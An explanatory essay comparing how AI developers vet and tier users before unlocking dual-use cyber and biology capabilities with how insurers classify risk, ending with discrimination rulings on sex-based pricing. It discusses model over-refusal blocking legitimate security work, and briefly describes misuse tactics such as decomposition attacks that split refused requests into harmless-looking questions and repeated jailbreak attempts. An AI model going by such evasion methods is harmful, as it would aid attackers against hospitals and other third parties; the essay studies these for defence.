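# Scoring AI users by risk before granting dangerous capabilities, and what insurance teaches about it

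## How AI developers sort their users, and how insurers sort customers

AI developers now restrict some capabilities of their most advanced models to people and organisations they have approved. They do this mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. To choose whom to approve, a developer has to estimate from little evidence how likely each applicant is to do harm. Insurers have made related estimates for well over a century. They group customers by expected losses, then charge each group accordingly or turn some people away. Their old disputes over accuracy, fairness and law bear on the newer ones about AI.

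Suppose a security researcher and a criminal each give a model the source code of the same hospital booking system and ask it to find the vulnerabilities. The researcher works for the supplier and will fix whatever turns up, while the criminal plans to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Their requests may be identical, and so may the correct answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started its first access programme for security work in February 2026 with this problem in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could lead to a responsible patch or to a break-in, and that restrictions which ignore the difference had already slowed down people working in good faith.

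Such work is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A developer that looks only at the request must help both legitimate and malicious users or refuse both, so developers have begun to consider who is asking. A *gated capability* is one that a developer switches off by default and allows only for approved users, and each level of approval is an *access tier*.

Approval can make a model much more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol with and without approval at the lower of OpenAI's two tiers. The testers asked for proof-of-concept exploits, small working attacks that demonstrate a flaw is real. The model completed 5% of these tasks under ordinary safeguards and 90% with approval. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sells one model under two names. According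 to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only approved users get Mythos. Because the restrictions are in the safeguards around the model, a developer can lift them for one account and keep them for another.

### The evidence developers use

Developers draw on verified identity, on credentials together with a stated purpose, and on how an account behaves over time.

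Identity checks come from banking, where a *know-your-customer check* (KYC) establishes who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before the bank serves them. Anthropic runs its checks through an outside company, Persona Identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an individual to present a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may also require a live selfie. Photocopies, digital licences, student cards and employee badges do not count. Someone applying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

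An identity check ties an account to a person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name and gives an investigator somewhere to start. Passing the check reveals little about intent, because criminals can also have valid identity documents.

Credentials and a stated purpose are more direct evidence of what someone will do. A defensive purpose is more plausible if the person has a certificate in penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses), a public record of finding and reporting flaws, or an employer with a security department. Many honest people, especially self-taught researchers, have none of these.

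Behaviour is the only evidence that does not depend on what an applicant says or can document, but a developer has none of it until the person starts using the model. Behaviour matters because checking requests one at a time could miss an attack. In its planning for misuse, OpenAI assumes that a user may break a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products.

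### OpenAI: Daybreak and account enforcement

OpenAI's access programme for security work is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for routine defensive work: sorting reported vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Approved users get what OpenAI calls "reduced refusals": the model and its filters turn down fewer security requests. Which models this applies to depends on the tier.

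| Models | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
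| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue users can work with the newest general models but get no extra latitude on them because of the jump in ability that came with GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

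Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is open only to businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals hold it as an exception. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Only the last factor measures benefit, so an applicant who protects a great deal of software has a stronger case than an equally trustworthy one who protects little. A commercial contract alone does not guarantee access. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. The extra latitude stays off until an administrator enables it and the user selects it for the request, and some filters always remain in place.

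People who hold approval as individuals must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device used to log in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to register at least one key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for secure login. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Anyone whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply. The key guards against thieves, whom vetting cannot catch because they take over an approved account and benefit from its owner's good record.

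After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI withdrew access from some individual Blue users, apologised, and asked them to reapply under the current rules. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

The tiers determine who gets more than ordinary access. OpenAI also restricts accounts based on how people use them. When an account crosses a set threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human one. The company looks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. It may then add monitoring, move the account to a stricter blocking setting, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or cut off the most advanced biology and cyber capabilities. In the worst cases, it suspends or bans the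 account.

One of these measures changes how the model responds. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under this boundary, the model declines most of the dual-use requests that the standard policy allows, so two customers who have never applied for special access can get different answers to the same question. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context for the higher-risk accounts.

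A milder consequence is temporary safety checks on everything an account sends, including requests that have nothing to do with security or biology. Under rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, a high volume of flagged requests can trigger these checks, and further flagged activity makes them last longer.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds on OpenAI's models through its API can temporarily lose access to the cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business has attached an identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI can suspend the one responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the suspension may cover the whole organisation, so one end user's behaviour can block access for everyone. Customers who want access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

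OpenAI's rules on hazardous biology and chemistry come closest to a system of strikes. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk threshold. An organisation that repeatedly hits high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days. If OpenAI has high confidence that an individual end user has broken the rules, that user faces a complete block, which the company cannot currently reverse. Across its services, OpenAI warns users about certain violations and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't respond in time.

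People doing authorised work can receive strikes too. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher who builds attack tools for authorised testing reports two warnings. OpenAI lifted the first after he explained his work but upheld the second, and he did not know what had triggered the second. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's description of account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool". The company presents its access programmes as the better route for such people.

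### Anthropic: three tiers and a file of evidence

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of approval until October 2026, when the company replaced it with three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
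| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

OpenAI's tiers differ largely in which models they unlock. Anthropic's three tiers all cover the same models, including Mythos, but differ in what work the safeguards permit. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

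The proof required increases sharply. For Defense Access, an applicant must verify an identity or a business, describe the security work and accept the terms. An organisation must also attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, organisations must use a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys.

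Red Team Access adds background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. It also calls for a file of evidence that varies with the applicant:

- A company's own red team, the staff who play the attacker, must document the company's security programme. A current certificate from an independent security audit will do, or a paid scheme for rewarding outside bug-finders that has run for at least a year. The team must name its lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
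- An established testing firm needs one recognised mark in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller firm with no such mark needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months.

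Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, in a public registry for example. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in depth with the US government, so there is no target date. To qualify, an organisation must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or payment networks, and list what it cannot get done with Red Team Access. Running such a system is not enough by itself.

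A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, and an applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it during the review. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees violations.

Security firms need a further approval to use the model for clients. Anthropic currently grants it only where the client cannot direct the model, as when the firm's staff review the work and hand over a finished report. Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026): someone who can receive only a patch or an alert is far less able to steer a model towards harm than someone who can type instructions into it. A developer therefore needs to know less about a person who can receive only such limited output.

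### Biology, and Google's programme

Both companies run separate programmes for the life sciences, which rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms require customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have also been able to use OpenAI's specialised life-science model through trusted access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). An older scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended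 use.

Anthropic has moved more slowly here. In August 2026 its general model Fable 5 still passed dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which left it unusable for professional biology research, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The trade publication R&D World then reported that selected US organisations were getting Mythos through an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that researchers can now apply to the programme. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so a firm in Anthropic's highest cyber tier still faces the same biology safeguards.

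Google started its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 to give defenders early access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, put the number of partners at more than 650, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google vets each organisation and leaves it to control access among its own staff. Under the terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. A partner may then give access only to its internal security, incident-response or testing teams, must track their use, and may not resell access.

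### Scores without numbers

AI developers use tiers, strikes and thresholds to sort users by risk, though none publishes a numerical risk score or calls the practice "scoring". Anthropic's three tiers rank applicants by how much trust they have earned. OpenAI instead classes some accounts as higher-risk and gives them a stricter model. A threshold requires a quantity to compare with it, such as a count of flagged requests or a classifier's output. *User risk score* is therefore a reasonable term for any estimate, in numbers or categories, of how likely a user is to misuse a capability. Withholding the number changes what users can find out and dispute, but a user placed in the wrong category is no better off than one given the wrong number.

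### How insurers classify risk

An insurance customer pays a modest, fixed premium, and in return the insurer covers a large, uncertain loss. This works because losses are far more predictable across thousands of people than for any one of them. To set the premium, the insurer takes the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its cost, and adds an amount for expenses and profit.

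Take a town with 1,000 drivers, where every crash costs $10,000 and nobody has more than one a year. Of these drivers, 800 are careful and have a 5% chance of crashing in a given year, so the expected loss for each is $500. The other 200 are reckless, with a 20% chance and an expected loss of $2,000. Each group accounts for $400,000 of expected losses. An insurer that covers the whole town needs $800,000 a year before expenses, and it can raise the money in two ways:

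| | Careful driver pays | Reckless driver pays | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | $800 | $800 | $800,000 |
| Two classes | $500 | $2,000 | $800,000 |

With one price, each careful driver pays $300 more than their expected loss, and the surplus covers the shortfall on reckless drivers. Charging the two classes separately removes this subsidy. *Risk classification* means sorting customers into groups by expected loss in order to price or refuse cover. *Actuarial fairness* is the view that each person should pay in proportion to their own expected loss. Competition pushes insurers towards risk classification whether or not they hold that view. In one form of *adverse selection*, a rival offers careful drivers $500, they leave the firm that charges $800, and that firm is left with customers who are worse risks on average.

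In the table, the insurer knows who is careful. In practice it sees age, address, type of car and driving record, which are imperfect signs of how someone drives. Suppose that in this town it can see only who crashed last year. On average, 40 of the 800 careful drivers will have crashed, through bad luck, and 40 of the 200 reckless ones. The group that crashed is therefore half careful and half reckless, with an average expected loss of $1,250. The 920 drivers with clean records include 160 reckless ones and have an average expected loss of about $761. If the insurer charges each driver the group's average, it collects $800,000, as before.

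So the insurer breaks even although its classification is wrong about many individuals, because it only needs the price in each class to match that class's average expected loss. Half of the people who pay the higher price are careful drivers, each charged $750 more than their true expected loss, and four-fifths of reckless drivers pay the lower price.

Actuaries have also worked out how far to trust a person's own record against the average for their class. The standard formula is

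estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average,

where Z, the *credibility* of the record, lies between 0 and 1. It equals n / (n + k), with n the number of years observed and k the ratio of two variances: how much results vary by luck for a given driver, divided by how much drivers truly differ from each other. In this town k is about 19. One year's record deserves a weight of roughly 5%, and ten years' record about 34%. A crash is so rare that a year with or without one says little about the driver.

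AI developers combine evidence in a similar way, but less formally. An applicant's profession, employer and certificates place them in a class, and the account's history then moves them up or down. A new account has no history, so developers have to decide by class alone, which partly explains why the higher tiers require so much paperwork.

### Where AI access departs from insurance

Insurers respond to risk mostly by charging more, while developers admit or refuse users. Insurers do turn some people away, and developers attach conditions such as hardware keys, seat limits and data retention, much as an insurer might demand better locks. But no developer offers the riskiest capabilities to doubtful customers at a higher rate, and it is hard to see what rate would make sense, since a criminal expecting a large ransom would pay it. This makes mistakes more serious. A careful driver put in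 the wrong class loses $750, whereas a researcher wrongly refused access to a tier cannot do the work with that model at all, and an attacker wrongly admitted gets everything the tier allows.

Insurers also have many past losses to learn from. Customers report their own crashes to get paid, so every year the insurer can compare each class's losses with its prediction and correct the price. Developers have few confirmed cases of serious misuse. Successful attackers don't report what they did, and developers can't observe what the people they refused would have done. What developers are assessing also keeps changing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December the company's access rules already covered two later generations. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its monitoring systems for the API and expects them to flag some legitimate security work, a kind of error that an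 actuary with decades of claims can quantify.

Misuse of AI harms third parties, while much insurance covers the customer's own house, health or life. Where insurance does cover injury to strangers, as motor insurance does, the premiums fund payments to victims. Access tiers have no such fund. A hospital whose records are locked in a cyberattack had no contract with the developer and no say in who got approval. OpenAI's biology terms require the customer to reimburse OpenAI if a third party wins damages over use that broke the rules, but this protects OpenAI rather than the victim, and only as far as the customer can pay. One scenario OpenAI plans for is an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences, which almost no customer could cover.

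An insurer cares about the average loss per customer relative to the premium, whereas a developer should care about total harm. If one approved user in 10,000 is an attacker, growing from 10,000 users to 100,000 raises the number of attackers from one to ten without changing the average. An insurer would accept that kind of growth because premiums grow along with claims. An insurer can also improve its average by losing customers. If half of the reckless drivers in the example move to a rival, the average expected loss of the remaining customers falls from $800 to about $667, but the town still has 80 crashes a year. Similarly, a developer doesn't protect the hospital by turning away an attacker who then finds an equally good model elsewhere. If it also turns away the researcher who would have patched the booking system, total harm may rise even though none of it came through the developer's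 own model.

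## The case for sorting users by risk

Supporters of sorting are concerned first with the honest people who get turned away. They argue that a developer that ignores who is asking still judges its users, because it treats them all as equally likely to be attackers.

### What the request leaves out

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens by asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade existing immunity. Wybitul places such questions in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A filter that checks only the text will refuse some legitimate users in this zone and answer some dangerous ones.

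Attackers can exploit a filter that lets grey-zone questions through. In a *decomposition attack*, they take a request that a model would refuse, such as how to help a virus evade the immune system, split it into ordinary-looking questions, and assemble the answers themselves. A developer can block this by refusing those questions too, but then the vaccine designer can't get answers to them either.

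A user's explanation in the chat can't show that they are legitimate, because an attacker can type the same thing. Deleting the dangerous knowledge from the model takes it away from legitimate users too. Wybitul concludes that the missing context has to come from outside the conversation, from something hard to fake such as an ID check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

The output of a biological design tool is as hard to judge as the request. These models propose new proteins or genomes, and a standard screen compares each proposal with the sequences of known pathogens. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, point out that a novel design passes this screen because it resembles no known pathogen. They add that no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or make a pathogen more dangerous. They would therefore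 also check whether the user can be trusted.

In cybersecurity, rules that ignore who the user is already hinder defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a flaw in React, a widely used web framework, to confirm that a fix has worked. Without approval, the user gets a warning or a refusal, although the flaw is public and anyone running the software has good reason to test the patch.

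Timing is another reason to sort users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage before offensive capabilities become widely available. Defenders benefit only if they get the strongest models before attackers do, and a developer can't arrange that without telling the two groups apart. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* applies the same reasoning to biology, offering trusted access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on pandemic preparedness.

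### Identity and accountability

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that identity checks also deter misuse. An attacker has to get past verification before starting and again after a ban. Repeated bans matter because breaking a model's safeguards can take many tries. The paper mentions systems that resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. An attacker who needs a new identity after every ban can make far fewer attempts than one who needs only a new email address.

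Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model for identified users can also limit their use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. They would still allow anonymous use of weak models, and would require users to be vetted and traceable only for models near the frontier.

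How much all this deters users depends on what they have to lose. A researcher whose name is on file risks prosecution and the loss of a career, while an attacker beyond the reach of the police risks only the loss of an account. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme works best against people acting alone, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. They point to banking, where payment systems handle enormous volumes despite identity checks and monitoring. This is good evidence that honest customers will tolerate the checks, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent.

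### When better evidence admits more people

Developers present sorting as a way to widen access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the evidence of trust. The company wants objective criteria, such as strong identity verification, and thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still chooses the criteria, and some, such as how far an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, require considerable judgement.

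A simple example shows when evidence widens access. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a capability and 20 of them are attackers. Half of the honest applicants hold a professional certificate, but only two of the attackers do. Count each honest user admitted as one unit of benefit, and compare two levels of harm:

| Harm from each attacker admitted | Net benefit of admitting everyone | Net benefit of admitting certificate holders only |
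|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | −100,020 | +29,990 |
| 4,000 units | +19,980 | +41,990 |

At 10,000 units of harm, a developer that knows nothing about its applicants should refuse them all, while one that can see the certificates can admit 49,990 honest people. At 4,000 units, the uninformed developer should admit everyone, while one that can see the certificates has a reason to shut out the 49,990 honest people who don't have one. Sorting improves the total in both cases, though it widens access in the first and narrows it in the second.

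### Wybitul: verification inside the decision to refuse

Wybitul proposes a system that assesses the content and the user together. The developer and experts in each field would first divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. Existing biosafety rules mostly deal with whole organisms, so the experts would need finer categories. They might split work on a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running specialised equipment. They would rate each part by how often it is used for harmless and harmful purposes.

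The developer then attaches a check to each category. Wybitul's example for pathogen biology looks like this:

| Risk | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity verification |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

While the model writes an answer, a classifier tests whether the text falls into a restricted category. If it does, only users who have passed the matching check get the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that names the check to complete. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user.

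Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement for requests that models already refuse. The developer asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse, so users can accept the refusal, as they do today, or verify and get an answer. This holds only if the developer doesn't start refusing unverified users more often. It may feel freer to do so once approved users have another way to get answers, and people who can't verify would then be worse off than before.

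Requiring verification for requests that models now answer takes away some access, and Wybitul tries to set an upper bound on that loss. A keyword search of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans matched 0.85% to topics related to pathogen biology. Even a crude system that demanded verification for all of them would therefore affect less than 1% of use. For comparison, Wybitul cites an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

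Some users would bear more of this burden than average. A virologist might face the check every day, though virologists are also the people most likely to hold a biosafety certificate. People who often ask such questions but have no certificate would lose the most, including researchers in countries that don't issue one. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them in the meantime.

Wybitul proposed the system without having tested the classifiers, but OpenAI and Anthropic now run cyber programmes that follow much the same logic. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without approval show how much usefulness a developer can restore for people it trusts.

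### Know Your Scientist: institutions that vouch for their members

Feldman and colleagues would have universities, hospitals, government laboratories and companies do most of the vetting. These organisations already check the people they hire and train, and many have biosafety committees. A protein designed on a computer also has to be made and tested in a laboratory before it has any effect, which usually requires an institution. The scheme's three tiers are successive safeguards that apply to every user, unlike the access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

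In Tier I, a researcher applies through their institution, which vouches for them by confirming who they are and what they do, and by endorsing the intended use. The organisation that runs the model (the host) keeps a list of institutions whose endorsement it accepts. It might accept many for a small protein model and very few for a model that can design a whole genome. The host refuses anyone who is on government sanctions or terrorism lists or has a conviction under biological weapons laws. An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as an independent researcher, but is then responsible for that person.

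In Tier II, the host screens the model's output for similarity to known pathogens and dangerous functions, and compares any match with the user's stated purpose. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can see that they fit the project and let the work continue. If a user who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes generates similar sequences, the host reviews the mismatch more closely and may freeze the output in the meantime.

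In Tier III, the host monitors each user's activity over time for repeated flags or work that drifts from the declared purpose. When enough signals accumulate, a person reviews the case. The host can't suspend or revoke access automatically.

Users who misrepresent their work would lose access, and an institution that keeps vouching for such people could lose it for all its members. Hosts would also share lists of excluded users so that a banned user couldn't move to a competitor. The US Federal Select Agent Program already divides the work of controlling dangerous pathogens in a similar way. Federal law determines which agents to control and who may never handle them, while registered institutions manage day-to-day access.

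Tier II relies on the same screening that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate. They answer that the screening now only has to raise an alert, which a person then judges. This helps with false alarms, since a reviewer can clear the vaccine developer, but it does nothing about a novel design that never sets off an alert. The host then has only the institution's word and the user's behaviour over time to go on, and Feldman and colleagues concede that a slow, careful insider would be hard to catch.

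The penalties also give institutions a reason to turn outsiders away. A university that sponsors an independent researcher risks its own standing and may gain little. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, but the university may have refused only out of caution.

### DeepMind: an access review

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, outlines a review that a developer could run itself. The developer first works out how attackers might exploit a dual-use capability, weighs the risks against the benefits, and decides which uses justify access. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit protocols for dual-use research to a university review body. The developer checks their government ID, searches terrorist lists and news reports, and looks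 through their past queries. A long record of harmless queries counts in an applicant's favour, as a clean driving record does with an insurer.

After approving a user, the developer watches for the signs that banks look for, such as a sudden jump in use, a change in the account's ownership or connections from high-risk countries. Shah and colleagues note that location may be reliable evidence only if the developer bans VPNs, services that hide where a connection comes from. They would also penalise attempts to evade the monitoring. When bank customers began splitting up transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit, US lawmakers made the splitting a crime. A decomposition attack similarly splits a harmful task into small questions, but it is harder to punish fairly because ordinary researchers also ask one small question at a time.

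The paper also discusses when to check permission. A developer could keep the dual-use capabilities in a separate model for approved users, or give everyone the full model and check permission only when a request draws on one of those capabilities. The second approach lets more people use the full model, and those who never make a sensitive request don't need a review.

### The insurers' case

Insurers have had to defend sorting for much longer. Kenneth Abraham's 1985 article *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* describes conflicting attitudes toward it. Charging different prices to people with different expected losses seems natural. But insurance is also a way for a group to share its members' losses, and the more finely an insurer divides the group, the less its members share.

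One argument for actuarial fairness is that careful people should not subsidise reckless ones, as they do in the town of 1,000 drivers when everyone pays the same price. Spencer Kimball, an insurance law scholar, thought insurers should measure the burden each customer brings to the fund and "charge exactly for it, no more and no less". *Premium Justice*, a law review article that quotes him, objects that hardly any other market works this way. A shop that delivers anywhere for a flat fee makes nearby customers subsidise distant ones, and few people think this is unfair.

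*Premium Justice* defends risk-based prices on other grounds, by asking how much each customer gains from having insurance. Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Each would pay 25% more than his expected costs to avoid the uncertainty, so cover is worth $6,250 to Charles and $4,375 to David. If the insurer has no costs of its own, it can set prices in two ways:

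| | Charles pays | Charles gains | David pays | David gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $4,250 | $2,000 | $4,250 | $125 |
| Risk-based prices | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,500 | $875 |

Insurance creates $2,125 of benefit whether or not prices depend on risk, but risk-based prices divide it more equally. The argument works only if people at higher risk value insurance more, and it sets aside the bad luck that Charles started with. *Premium Justice* accepts that society may owe him help, but argues against providing it through insurance prices.

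Economists add that classifying customers by risk can limit adverse selection and make insurance markets more efficient, though *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) acknowledges that it may also make them less equitable.

Another argument for sorting is that it rewards people for taking care. A reckless driver who becomes careful saves $1,500 a year with two prices but only about $1.50 with one, because the reduction in losses is spread over all 1,000 customers. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care *moral hazard*.

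The incentive to take care also shrinks when the insurer has poor evidence of who is careful. Suppose it knows only who crashed last year, and charges those drivers $1,250 and everyone else $761. A reckless driver who becomes careful cuts the chance of a crash from 20% to 5%, but saves only about $73 a year in premiums on average.

### From price to access

The subsidy argument mostly fails when sorting decides access rather than price. Careful drivers pay for reckless ones because all the premiums go into one fund, but a penetration tester's bill doesn't rise when an attacker gets approval, because the attacker's victims bear the loss. Sharing a service with attackers does burden honest users in one way, since they have to work under safeguards strict enough for the worst attackers. Sorting can relieve approved users of that burden, so the subsidy argument holds to that extent.

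The example of Charles and David does not support refusing people. Charles pays more under risk-based prices but still gains $1,250. If the insurer turned him away, he would gain nothing and the total benefit would fall from $2,125 to $875. In AI access, the closest equivalent to a higher premium is a stricter condition, such as closer monitoring, longer data retention or a narrower set of permitted tasks. An honest applicant with thin credentials could then keep working, with less privacy and convenience. By the standard of actuarial fairness, such conditions are better than refusal if they reduce the risk enough, which they may not do for the most dangerous capabilities.

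The incentive argument carries over to AI better, and may even be stronger there. Insured drivers still have their own safety as a reason to be careful, but a user who fails to protect an approved account may suffer little when a thief uses it to attack a hospital. Without conditions on access, that user has less reason to be careful. OpenAI's hardware keys and Anthropic's rule on replacing API keys reward precautions that users control and developers can check. A university would likewise have a reason to supervise its researchers if the whole institution could lose access.

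Incentives are weaker where people don't know what counts against them, or can't change it. The security researcher who received a second warning from OpenAI without learning the cause could not tell what to do differently. A self-taught tester can't gain an employer's backing by working carefully. *Premium Justice* raises a similar difficulty in insurance, where charging more for skydiving or dead smoke-alarm batteries is uncontroversial, but charging more for traits that people may or may not control is disputed. Better terms also won't turn someone planning an attack into an honest user. They may persuade that person to give up or go elsewhere, but they more reliably make honest users more careful.

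## The case against sorting people, and for judging requests instead

Insurers defend sorting on the assumption that an accurate classification is fair. Courts in the United States and Europe have each struck down a classification without faulting the statistics behind it.

### The individual and the average

The American case, *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), concerned the pension scheme of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the Department made female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this broke federal employment discrimination law.

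Both sides agreed that women as a class live longer than men, but the Court objected that many individual women do not. A woman who died early had taken home less pay throughout her career and got nothing back. The justices reasoned that the law protects individuals, so an employer can't turn a tall woman away from a job that requires height because women are shorter on average. They also pointed out that race predicts life expectancy. In 1973 a white baby in the United States could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, yet no one could reasonably read the law as allowing different take-home pay by race.

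Ending the surcharge didn't have to cost the men much. Suppose each man had paid $100 a month and each woman $114.84. The Department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees, so a single rate of $102.47 would have raised the same sum, with each man paying $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less.

The justices limited the ruling. They refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the surcharge lawful, and they left employers free to set aside equal sums and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) narrowed that freedom, ruling that an employer may not offer its staff pensions that pay women less each month for the same contributions, even if outside insurers provide them.

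Europe took longer. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from letting sex affect what individuals pay, but it let member states grant an exemption where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and a consumer organisation called Test-Achats challenged it. Kokott (2010), the European Court of Justice's adviser on the case, doubted in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* that the exemption could reflect equal treatment, since insurers could charge men and women differently in one country but not for the same product in another. The court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011) declared the exemption invalid because it had no time limit. The exemption ended on 21 December 2012, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others*.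 The reasoning is narrower than in Manhart because it depends on the EU having adopted equal treatment as its rule and then let countries depart from it indefinitely.

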